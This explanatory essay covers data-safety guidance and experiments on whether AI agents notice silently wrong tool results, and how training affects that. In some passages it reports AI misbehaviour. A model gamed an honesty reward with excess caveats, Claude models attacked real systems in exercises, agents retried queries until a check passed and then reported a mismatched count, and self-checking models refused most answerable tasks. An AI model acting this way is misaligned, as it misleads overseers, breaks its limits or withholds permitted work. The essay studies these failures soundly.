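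UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires the manufacturer to present a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. The standard lists matters that the argument should address but leaves most technical choices to the manufacturer. This makes it flexible enough to cover a map that changes every day, but it also makes the result depend heavily on how hard the assessor questions the argument.

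Aviation's approach is the strongest of these at keeping data unaltered and replacing it on schedule. The safety case best suits data that changes at unpredictable times, because the manufacturer can include the car's own sensors in the argument. None of these approaches can guarantee that the original measurements were correct.

### Is there evidence that the guidance works?

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's Data Safety Initiative, the working group behind the guidance, started meeting in 2013 because its members thought existing standards did not deal with data adequately. They had good reason to think so, because many of the accidents on their list involved simple errors in organisations with elaborate safety procedures. The list is evidence that better methods are needed, but not that any particular method would have prevented the accidents.

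The case for the guidance rests on expert agreement and on techniques that engineers already use elsewhere. The guidance does not compare error rates between organisations that use it and those that don't. In version 3.7, the Safety-Critical Systems Club also checks that the guidance's objectives support its principles, and concedes that this does not quite prove that every objective is necessary. This check can show that the guidance is coherent, but not that it reduces accidents.

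A better test of the guidance would use error seeding, which does not require waiting for accidents. The Club already recommends this technique, in which engineers deliberately put errors into data to test their checks. If a team adds 20 false heights to the drone's map and its checks find 18, the checks have caught 90% of the false heights. If the same checks also find nine genuine errors, there were probably about ten, so about one remains. This estimate is sound only if the false heights are about as hard to find as the genuine errors. Researchers could give the same seeded map to teams with and without the guidance and compare the results.

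Some definitions also need revision. In version 4.0, the list of properties defines accuracy as having enough detail for the intended use, while the glossary defines it as closeness to the true value. A height recorded to the nearest centimetre but wrong by 45 m would meet the first definition but not the second.

Even without trial results, the method is useful because it makes engineers consider each property separately. A team that asked whether a restart could make the Cambrian line's speed restrictions incomplete would have had a reason to look for a way to detect missing restrictions. The scores are less convincing, because a small change in how a team rates one characteristic can move the level up or down.

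### Agents that choose their own sources

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's material on AI in version 3.7 is mostly about training data. It advises engineers to look for bias, include rare but dangerous situations, and keep training data separate from validation data. It also warns against relying fully on an AI system's output without verifying it. A second appendix covers wider concerns such as job losses and fake images. The Club illustrates the risk of AI systems making things up with two chatbots' opinions on the subject, but these add little evidence.

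The second volume of Version 4.0 has two chapters on AI and machine learning. The Club lists further work on language models and generative AI among its planned improvements.

The greater difficulty is that the process assumes engineers can identify the data in advance. They list the artefacts, define the interfaces with other systems, assign levels and then choose treatments. This works for the drone's map, but an agent built on a language model may search the web, open a shared folder or read an internal wiki, and nobody can assess every page it might find. The Club recognises a similar problem with autonomous vehicles, whose safety cases cannot be updated each time a vehicle learns something new. It suggests that the safety case should allow for changes in the data, but doesn't explain in detail how to do this for an agent.

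A DSAL also depends on how the data is used, and an agent can change that use quickly. An error in an old wiki page may do no harm when an agent consults it to explain a system's history, but the page needs much stronger evidence of its accuracy if the agent then uses it to decide which server to delete. Under the sixth principle, someone should reassess the data when its use changes, but an agent may change the use when nobody is monitoring it.

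One solution is to restrict the agent to approved sources. This makes the ordinary process possible again, but it removes some of the flexibility that makes such agents useful. An approved source can also still become outdated.

Another approach is to set requirements for actions instead of sources. The harness could let an agent read anything, but allow it to delete a server only after a fresh query to the live system confirms which server it is and that nothing is using it. This follows the Club's third principle, since the check protects the system against data that nobody has assured. Designers can set these requirements in advance because they can usually list an agent's most dangerous actions, even when they cannot list everything it will read.

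Labels would help too. The Club recommends attaching details such as the source, version and expiry date to data, and says that suppliers who do not know their users should state the level to which they produced the data. A harness could compare that level with the one an action requires. Few web pages or internal documents have such labels, and an agent would still need a reason to trust a label it found. Until that changes, an agent can use an unlabelled page to decide where to look, but should not rely on it alone for an action it cannot undo.

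## Experiments on whether AI agents notice wrong data

Fixed rules can force a check before a dangerous action, but nobody can write a rule for every wrong value an agent may meet. An agent that noticed wrong values by itself would catch some that the rules miss. To test whether agents notice, researchers give an agent a false value that looks normal and record what it does next. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this kind, covering silent errors in calculators and robot planning tasks. Several later experiments build on it.

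An agent may adopt a wrong value because it never suspects an error, or because it suspects one but doesn't check. It may also check against a source that is wrong too, or find the right value and still answer with the wrong one. A count of wrong answers doesn't show which of these happened, so newer studies also record the agent's steps before it answers.

### Changing the result and leaving the table alone

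In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested agents that answer questions about small tables of sales, stock, advertising campaigns and clinics. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, puts a program between the agent and its tools. The tool runs normally, but the program changes the result before the agent receives it. The call still reports success, and the table stays correct.

For example, an agent asks which store had the highest revenue. The table shows Store B, with $450,000, but the agent receives "Store A" with the same amount. Checking whether the amount is plausible would not reveal the error, but rereading the table would. Other alterations multiply a total, swap the treated and untreated groups in an experiment, or supply an outdated description of a column. Each agent does every task with and without the alteration, so the difference between the two runs measures the alteration's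 effect.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Success | The final answer is right |
| Checking | The agent gathers fresh, relevant evidence after receiving the altered result |
| Adoption | The final answer is the planted wrong one |
| Adoption without checking | The agent gives the wrong answer without gathering evidence or pointing out a problem |
| Adoption after checking | The agent gathers fresh evidence and still gives the wrong answer |

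A remark that a result "may need verification" does not count as checking, because it produces no evidence. The success measure covers all runs, while the other measures cover only runs in which an altered result reached the agent.

Tao and Yin ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three harnesses:

| Harness | Success with normal results | Success with an altered result | Fall in percentage points | Adoption without checking |
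|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 | 27% |

The drops understate the effect on agents that received bad data, because the average includes the 14% to 26% of runs in which no altered result reached the agent, and those runs raise it.

A smaller set of 58 tasks compared three models, with results averaged over the same harnesses:

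| Model | Numerical tasks: normal | Numerical tasks: altered | Label and meaning tasks: normal | Label and meaning tasks: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99% | 49% | 100% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 78% | 94% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86% | 53% | 100% | 67% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well on the numerical tasks when the data was correct, so a test with only correct data would not have revealed the difference between them. Results also depended on the harness, but the better harness varied with the type of task. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 32% of the altered numerical tasks in LangGraph and 62% in smolagents, but on the label tasks it succeeded 79% of the time in LangGraph and 46% in smolagents.

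### Why a second attempt helped

Tao and Yin then tried four methods on the 118 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Method | Success with an altered result |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% |
| A second attempt told to check the first answer | 90% |
| The same, with a list of things to check in both attempts | 97% |

Simply starting again worked best. The software altered only one result across both attempts, so later calls returned correct data. An agent could succeed on its second attempt without noticing that anything had been wrong.

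The instruction to check may have worked better than the 90% in the table suggests, because that figure comes from automatic scoring. On 20 tasks that people also scored, the method got 80% from the automatic scorer and 100% from the people. Even so, there is no sign that asking for verification worked better than an ordinary retry.

A more controlled experiment isolated the effect of the evidence, using 24 questions about three public tables and running the second stage twice for each question. When the second stage supplied correct data, agents that started again were right all 48 times, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right 47 times. When every relevant value was wrong, neither group gave a correct answer.

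Retrying also fails if the checks are corrupted. In 1,572 further runs, the software altered each eligible result with a probability between 25% and 100%. Tao and Yin found 101 cases in which an agent checked a corrupted result and still adopted it. In 78 of these, every relevant check returned corrupted data, so the agents had not ignored good evidence. In the other 23, at least one check came back unaltered, but the scorer could identify the correct answer in only one case. The Cambrian signallers also relied on a bad check when they compared their list with an out-of-date screen.

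Even the successful checks relied on the same tables, though not on the altered result. If a table had been wrong, neither starting again nor reviewing would have helped.

### Silent faults in public research databases

Retrying helps when a fault is temporary, but faults in real services often persist. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested 15 public research APIs (application programming interfaces, which let programs query a database). They sent requests with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name.

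Eleven of the 15 APIs failed silently on at least one kind of mistake. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole unfiltered set. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. Of the 14 APIs that could be tested for incomplete results, six returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. Three ignored a filter if its value contained a typo.

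An ignored filter can raise a count but never lower it, just as a lost speed restriction can only raise the permitted speed. The API ignores the filter every time, so repeating the query returns the same wrong number.

### Testing a count with two more queries

Dip and colleagues designed a system called SilentGuard, in which the harness tests each count before the model can rely on it. Every record that meets condition A either meets condition B or does not, so the counts should satisfy this identity:

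N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a catalogue contains 120 tumour samples. The quality label is "pass" for 90 of them, "pass with warning" for 20 and "fail" for 10. An agent asks how many tumour samples have the label "pass". The harness sends the agent's query and two more:

| What the API does | Tumour and "pass" | Tumour and not "pass" | All tumour | Do the first two add up to the third? |
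|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 90 | 30 | 120 | Yes |
| Ignores the quality filter | 120 | 120 | 120 | No, they make 240 |
| Ignores the word "not" | 90 | 90 | 120 | No, they make 180 |
| Accepts any label that starts with "pass" | 110 | 10 | 120 | Yes |

The check catches the ignored filter but does not show that the right answer is 90. If the API cannot handle "not", the check rejects a count that was right. It also misses the last fault, because the two wrong counts still add up. Although the check uses new evidence, all of it comes from the same API, so it cannot catch errors that are consistent with one another.

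For a query with more conditions, the harness repeats the test for each one. Three conditions need six extra queries.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

To measure what agents do with such a check, Dip and colleagues wrote 36 counting questions about a catalogue of 400 invented records. The server returned only totals, so the agents could not count the records themselves. Each fault lasted for the whole run. The main experiment tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on six types of fault.

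| What happened after a count failed the check | Wrong answers | Correct answers | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there was no check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| The harness warned the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| The harness warned the agent, whose instructions allowed it to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| The harness withheld the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

The first requirement is enough evidence to tell whether a result is trustworthy. The researchers asked another language model to judge this for each result. When the judge saw only the request and the response, agents gave wrong answers in 71.7% of runs if they received its verdict as advice, and in 70.8% if the harness blocked the results it flagged. When the judge also saw the extra queries, blocking reduced wrong answers to 6.1% of runs, but agents that received the verdict as advice were still wrong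 in 71.2%.

In many of these runs, the agents noticed the problem but still gave the number. After warnings from an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

Among the changes of wording, permission to abstain made the largest difference. A short instruction told the agent to say that the count could not be determined if it could not confirm it. This worked only alongside a warning, since a similar instruction without the warning left 73.3% of answers wrong. One explanation is that training and scoring have usually rewarded models for guessing. The effect varied by model, with wrong answers ranging from 0% to 59%.

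Enforcement made the results much more uniform, and no model was above 4%. When a count fails the check, the harness repeats the request. If the count fails again, the harness removes the number from the response and adds an instruction not to guess. It then accepts only a count that has passed the check. It rejects any other count twice, then returns the answer that the count cannot be determined.

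Hiding the failed count from the agent matters, as does rejecting the answer. In a version that left the count visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. In about half of those cases, the agent had tried different queries until one passed, then reported that query's count even though the query answered a different question.

More capable models had the same problem. Without a guard, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of faulty runs, a higher rate than any open-weight model's average. A warning cut this to 11.3%, but two related models, Terra and Luna, still gave wrong answers in 53.9% and 63.2% of runs with a warning. When the harness withheld the count, none of the three gave wrong answers in more than 1.4% of runs.

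These three models could also run the check themselves if told to. Their rate of wrong answers then averaged only 4.5%, but their accuracy on tasks with no fault fell from 92% to 20%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer. When the harness ran the check instead, their accuracy on those tasks was 98%.

### What withholding gives up

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by abstaining and seldom recovers the right value. With it, correct answers in faulty runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from runs where the API ignored "not", since unguarded agents were wrong only 6.2% of the time with that fault. The loss was therefore largely due to false alarms.

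An alternative is for the harness to calculate the count in another way and supply the result. On the faults its designers had in mind, this automatic repair gave correct answers in 57.3% of runs and wrong ones in 3.0%. To test it on surprises, Dip and colleagues wrote six new faults after finishing the method and ran 216 tasks through the harness with no model involved:

| Method | Wrong | Correct | Unknown |
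|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 53 | 41 | 122 |
| Automatic repair | 102 | 79 | 35 |

Repair gave 38 more correct answers than SilentGuard but also 49 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. On the faults repair was built for, that threshold is about 44 times, so repair makes sense for well-understood faults and withholding answers makes sense for unfamiliar ones. The harness had also marked 49 of the wrong repairs as verified.

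Agents did recover the right value in a test on nine real APIs, where researchers gave them documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. The harness compared each request with the API's published list of filters, rejected the wrong name and returned the list, so the agent could often find the correct one. This comparison alone did just as well, with 21.0% wrong answers, so the count identity contributed little. API owners could prevent much of the problem by rejecting unknown names themselves.

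Checking a filter's name against the list does not catch a wrong value. In another experiment, the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, gave the wrong date format. The API ignored the dates without returning an error, and every answer was wrong when the list of names was the only check. A different check, changing the filter's value to see whether the count changes, reduced wrong answers to 20%, again mostly because the agent declined to answer.

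### When most alarms are false

The judge that saw the extra queries flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of clean ones. How far to trust its alarms depends on how common faults are. Here is what would happen in 1,000 runs:

| | A quarter of runs are faulty | One run in a hundred is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 250 | 10 |
| Faulty runs flagged | 206 | 8 |
| Clean runs flagged | 104 | 138 |
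| Share of alarms that are right | 66% | 5.6% |

If p is the share of runs that are faulty, d the share of those that the judge flags, and f the share of clean runs that it flags, then:

share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Half of the judge's alarms are correct when about 14% of runs are faulty. If only 1% were faulty, the judge would have to cut its false alarms from 13.9% of clean runs to about 0.8% for half of its alarms to be correct.

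If faults are rare, an agent will usually be right to ignore this judge's warnings, which complicates the finding that agents ignore warnings. A harness that blocked everything the judge flagged would withhold about 17 good results for each bad one. Halting all work at every alarm, as NATS's program did, would be far more disruptive.

The judge can still help decide which runs to check against an independent source. If one run in a hundred were faulty, it would flag 146 runs out of 1,000. Checking only those would find eight of the ten faults with about a seventh of the work of checking every run.

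A broken count identity is much stronger evidence than a judge's opinion, because if three counts do not add up, at least one of them must be wrong or mean something different. The check can still give false alarms on a real database if the total changes between queries, or if a record with a blank field counts as neither "pass" nor "not pass". Dip and colleagues found no false alarms when they replayed 49 correct answers from real APIs, but a true false-alarm rate of 6% would produce that result about one time in 20. At that rate, if one answer in a hundred were faulty, only about one alarm in seven would be right, even if the check caught every fault.

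### Stale, contradictory and empty results

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, compared silent faults with ones that produce an error message. Their software records an agent's normal run, then repeats it with one tool result changed. They tested five agents on ten scenarios for each of 12 faults. Two of the agents used the same Gemini model in different harnesses.

| Fault | What the agent had to do to pass | Average passes out of 10 |
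|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Report it and invent nothing | 8.6 |
| Error message | Report it and invent nothing | 9.4 |
| Stale data | Point out that the data may be out of date | 5.0 |
| Contradictory data | Report the conflict instead of choosing a side | 5.2 |
| Empty result | Treat it as missing information, not as a "no" | 4.2 |

In one scenario, the user asked for the most recent figure for India's population. The tool gave all five agents the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, with the year in a separate field. Three agents presented this figure as current, and the other two gave a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion.

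A retry raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 to 10, because a second request can succeed after a lost connection. Retrying does not update an old record, and the agent's score on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 whichever fix the researchers tried.

The low score for empty results is worrying because an agent that treats "no results" as "no restrictions" would repeat the Hong Kong computer's error. Mazumder and Lia wrote the scenarios for silent data faults themselves and suggest treating the findings as a hypothesis. The contrast with error messages is therefore more informative than the exact scores.

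### From noticing an error to correcting it

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined what happens after an agent suspects an error. Their agents worked for online shopping businesses on tasks such as recommending products or suggesting topics for a live broadcast. In a typical error, a customer mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens, and the profile tool reports an interest in "blockchain" instead of local sports.

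Each agent took over a half-finished job from the same point. In one version the last result was correct, in another it was wrong with no sign of an error, and in the third the last step had obviously failed and left no value. Across ten models, the success rate was 72% to 83% with the correct result, 51% to 56% with the obvious failure and 28% to 40% with the hidden error.

The agents noticed the silent error in only 21% to 34% of runs. Wrong numbers were the easiest to notice, while wrong categories, such as "blockchain", did the most damage. An agent can notice that a category is wrong only if it connects the category with other information it has about the customer.

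By design, the original tool returned correct data if an agent repeated the same call. Agents that noticed the error succeeded 66% of the time if they called the tool again and 39% of the time if they did not. Some agents still failed after obtaining the right information. One merged two topics when the task was to choose one, and others added claims about the customer that no tool had supplied.

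Zhang and colleagues also told three models to consider whether each result was trustworthy before using it. The models noticed more errors and called the original tools more often, but their success rates improved only modestly. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors but succeeded no more often. This fits the SilentGuard results, in which warnings also changed what agents wrote more than what they answered.

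### Beliefs that have gone out of date

RITE contains no stale values, because its agents would have had no way to recognise them. Other experiments give agents a way to recognise stale values and test whether the agents use it.

*BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) studied facts that changed after a model's training ended. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. The model could be asked directly whether he is alive, or indirectly, by requesting names of veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book on programming languages. The researchers kept an indirect question only if the model named the affected person in all three trial runs without internet search. If the model then left that person out when it could search, it had probably discovered the change.

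At high reasoning effort, nearly all eight models answered at least 96% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. When the models used their makers' own search tools, accuracy on the indirect questions fell by a median of 27.5 percentage points at high effort and 40.5 at low effort. The falls were smaller for people who had left public office, perhaps because models predict that officeholders will change.

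Most of the failures happened because the models did not search. In a shared harness that recorded every search, Claude Opus 4.7 at low reasoning effort answered 68% of the indirect questions about deaths without searching. When it searched at least twice, it was right 79% of the time. More reasoning helped mainly because it led models to search. GPT-5.4 improved from 35.5% to 94.5% on these questions when its reasoning effort was raised.

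*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gave each agent six inherited notes and enough time to look up the sources of only two before making a business decision. One note prohibited a discount because the company had once lost customers over it. A later record had withdrawn the prohibition, but the note did not include this change.

Agents looked up the outdated note's source about 20% of the time, less than the 33% expected if they had picked two notes at random. When Nakayashiki removed the prohibition from the note, agents looked up its source 67% of the time. They seem to have treated a firm prohibition as settled. In the main run, 77% of decisions followed the outdated note. This fell to 3% when Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to show the agent the current record.

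That intervention depended on knowing which note was stale, information that a real system would not have. But in a further experiment, a general instruction to prefer notes that limit a possible action worked nearly as well. Adding the date of the latest source record to each note had little effect on which notes the agents chose. The outdated prohibition made agents reject a good option, whereas most of the wrong data in railway and spacecraft accidents allowed a harmful one. Trusting an outdated note could also be dangerous if the note described an action as safe.

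Nakayashiki's agents nearly always followed the current record once they had seen it. Those in *STALE* often did not, even though the new information was in their conversation. In one example, a user says he cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55.2% of the tests overall. When a later remark concerned the same fact as the old belief, it correctly identified 92% of outdated beliefs if asked about them directly. It passed only 30% of the tests in which the user's request took the old belief for granted.

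The difference probably comes from how explicitly the new information replaced the old. Nakayashiki's archive marked the old record as superseded, while *STALE* required the agent to infer, for example, that somebody with a broken leg will not be cycling. The researchers built a memory system that does some of this inference in advance by deciding, when new information arrives, which old memories to retire. It raised the score of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%.

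### From small tasks to real operations

These experiments are good at showing cause. Tao and Yin changed one result and kept the task, the model and the table the same, so they could attribute the fall in success to that change. Observers of a real business can rarely isolate one change in this way.

The experiments do not show how often agents meet wrong data in practice. Dip and colleagues found real faults in real APIs, but they sent the mistaken requests deliberately. The frequency matters a lot for long jobs. If one tool call in 1,000 fails silently, about 5% of 50-call jobs will include at least one silent fault. If the rate is one in 100,000, about 0.05% will.

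It is also hard to tell whether small tasks are easier or harder than real ones. ToxicBench's numerical tables have between four and 12 rows, so an agent can reread the whole table, which it could not do with a million rows. But an agent cannot know what to expect from 400 invented records. With real data, a model that knows roughly how many compounds have been tested against a disease might be suspicious of a count 691 times too high.

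Many of the tasks also make recovery easier than it may be in practice. In RITE, calling the tool again returns correct data, and in most of ToxicBench the agent can go back to a correct table. The Titan IV's engineers, by contrast, compared their constant with a table that contained the same error, so rereading the table would not have revealed it.

Most of the tasks end with an answer or a recommendation, so they do not show whether an agent would be more careful before deleting a database or moving a vehicle. The percentages will soon be out of date as models improve. The comparisons between methods may remain valid longer, because withholding a failed count worked for all ten models that Dip and colleagues tested, while the effect of a warning varied greatly among them.

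An operator could get more relevant figures by planting errors in a copy of its own system. The agent would work on real requests, but its answers and actions would have no effect outside the copy. Staff would alter a small share of the tool results and record how many of the errors the agent noticed, how many it checked and how many it adopted. They could also use the unaltered results to measure how often it raised false alarms, which is hard to measure well in a test made up mostly of faults.

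## Training AI agents to question their inputs

Prompts and warnings have uneven effects on whether an agent doubts wrong data. Training might be more dependable because it changes the model's parameters. So far, it has made models more likely to stop when information is plainly missing or a task is plainly blocked. There is much less evidence that it helps them question a false value that looks normal.

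### What would count as success

A convincing result would have to show three things:

- The agent does better on kinds of error that its training did not include. If practice with wrong units helps only with wrong units, an ordinary program could do the same job more cheaply.
- It seldom raises false alarms on correct data. An agent that refused every task would get a perfect score on a test made up only of bad data.
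- It acts differently, by checking, stopping or changing its answer. A remark that the data may be unreliable is not enough.

Models can learn to express doubts about their inputs without becoming more careful. In February 2026, Anthropic found that its model Mythos Preview was earning a reward meant for honesty by adding many caveats to its replies. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments, which are training tasks together with the software that scores them.

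Cautious wording is also a poor guide to which answers are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, but so were 40.2% of unhedged answers, and 75.3% of all wrong answers were unhedged. Tao and Yin therefore score expressed doubt, checking and the final answer separately.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model scored this way should always guess, because a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. These included SWE-bench, which scores software patches, so the problem extends to the kind of work agents do. Giving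 a model a search tool does not remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better than abstaining whenever the search is inconclusive.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering becomes:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. For a model that is 60% sure, the thresholds work out as follows:

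| Threshold stated in the question | Deduction for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a few extra honesty tests would have little influence while developers kept tuning their models to the many tests that reward guessing.

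Unlike a student in an exam, an agent can also check its answer. Suppose a check deducts c points and always reveals the right answer. If the agent is confident enough to answer, the formula implies that checking raises its expected score when c is less than (1 − p)/(1 − t). An agent that is 98% sure should not give up 0.05 points for a check under ordinary scoring, where the limit is 0.02, but it should with a 90% threshold, which raises the limit to 0.2.

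The value of p depends on what the agent encounters in training. If every tool result is correct, checking takes time and never improves the score, so training encourages the agent to stop checking. A driverless car's network can learn to copy its stored map for the same reason. Right-or-wrong scoring always discourages abstaining, but it discourages checking mainly when the training data contains too few errors.

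### What happened to refusals during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) measured how this affects whether a model says that a problem has no answer. The researchers trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

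Refusals fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% afterwards. Another model was given a problem about a set of whole numbers, with key information deleted. It assumed that the set contained 18 numbers and worked out an answer that fitted the assumption.

The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions. Another model had made these through changes such as deleting a condition or making it vague. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward. In each pair of figures in the table, the first comes from ordinary training and the second from the mixed training.

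| Model | Refused unanswerable maths problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on school maths | Accuracy on competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

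The smallest model did not learn to refuse unless at least 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Larger shares lowered accuracy on solvable problems further, and Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from about 55% to 45% when half the training problems were unanswerable.

The most encouraging result is the transfer from mathematics to factual questions, because people had written those questions and the training contained nothing like them. The evidence on false alarms is weaker, because all five tests with answerable questions were in mathematics. A model that refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions may also have refused many that it could have answered. Some of the training also rewarded the wrong response, since about 13% of the altered problems that Song and colleagues sampled had not been properly made unanswerable.

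A missing value is also easier to notice than a false one. One of the original problems gives a speaking rate of 150 words a minute and asks for a suitable length for a speech of at least half an hour. Without the rate, the problem has no answer, but if a clerk mistypes it as 105, the problem can still be solved, giving a minimum of 3,150 words instead of 4,500. Practice at finding missing values would not help a model find that mistake.

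### Reasoning models and their successors

Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, get much of their skill from this kind of reinforcement learning. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that nobody could properly answer. One asks for a dog's drug dose at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight.

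One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained from answering 24% less on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science. When one of them had more room to reason, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. In a separate comparison of one model family at successive stages of training, abstention mostly improved in the early stages, then dropped after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

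The models' reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models had some internal grasp of whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain. Training may therefore need to teach models to act on their doubts more than to have them. A system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without causing many more needless refusals, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubted that it would fix the underlying weakness.

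These models are now old, and the comparison rests on only two pairs. Newer models behave differently when they can look things up. In 2026 tests by Phukan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort ran no search on 58.5% of the indirect questions about people who had died, compared with 2.5% at high effort. More reasoning about the dog's dose could only have produced a more elaborate guess, because no search could have found the dog's weight.

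Improvement is uneven, though. Claude Opus 4.7 still skipped the search on 23% of those questions at high effort. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models gave 471 answers to questions that left out what they referred to. Only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the gap, and 52.0% of the answers were wrong.

### Practice with broken tools

Agents can also train directly on failures. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) inserted failures into tool-using tasks and had GPT-5 write the recovery steps. They trained four open models on more than 50,000 runs, a fifth of them without failures. When the trained agent hits an error, it finds the closest match in a library of over 55 example failures and follows the recovery advice for that example.

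The table shows how often agents recovered from a failure. It separates the effect of the training from that of the library and includes agents trained only on successful runs.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on successful runs | Trained on failures | Trained on failures, with the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 24% | 33% | 61% | 90% |
| Qwen 14B | 38% | 33% | 73% | 95% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 50% | 51% | 81% | 96% |
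| Llama 8B | 22% | 49% | 49% | 80% |

Practice with failures clearly helped three of the models more than practice with successes did. It made no difference for Llama, where the whole advantage came from the library, which is closer to an outside check than to training.

Most of the failures that Vuddanti and colleagues list show up as an error code, a timeout or a garbled reply. A silent fault would give the agent no error to look up in the library. The study therefore mainly shows that training can improve what an agent does once it knows something has gone wrong. It reports no false-alarm rate, and GPT-5 both simulated the tools and graded the results.

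The paper's evidence on unfamiliar errors is also doubtful. For all four models, the recovery rates it gives for errors the agents had never encountered match those in its main results to one decimal place, so they do not look like the results of a separate test.

### Rewarding a model for accepting failure

The largest models in this evidence are Anthropic's. After several Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises, the company searched its training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It built 12 simulated scenarios in which a model has a motive to explain away a rule or a piece of evidence. A second model scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

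Some of Anthropic's training environments teach a model to respect limits. For example, engineers add a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to bypass the obstacle. To measure the effect of these environments, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with more of them.

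| Version of Mythos 5 | Mean score for biased reasoning | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 | 6 |
| Released version | 4.1 | 4 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

Either kind of training lowered the score, and the additional environments lowered it by another 1.3 points. The training did not include the scenarios, so the model seems to have learned something more general than when to give up on a blocked task. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, had mean scores of about 1.7 and 1.6, although Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning when it trained them.

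The comparison is limited to one training run of each kind, simulated scenarios and a grader that is itself a model. The released version was also trained with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, which could explain part of the gap if the other version had no such penalty. Anthropic did not find a root cause. The test also measures only whether a model reads evidence fairly, and a model that does so could still fail to check a wrong figure that did not look suspicious.

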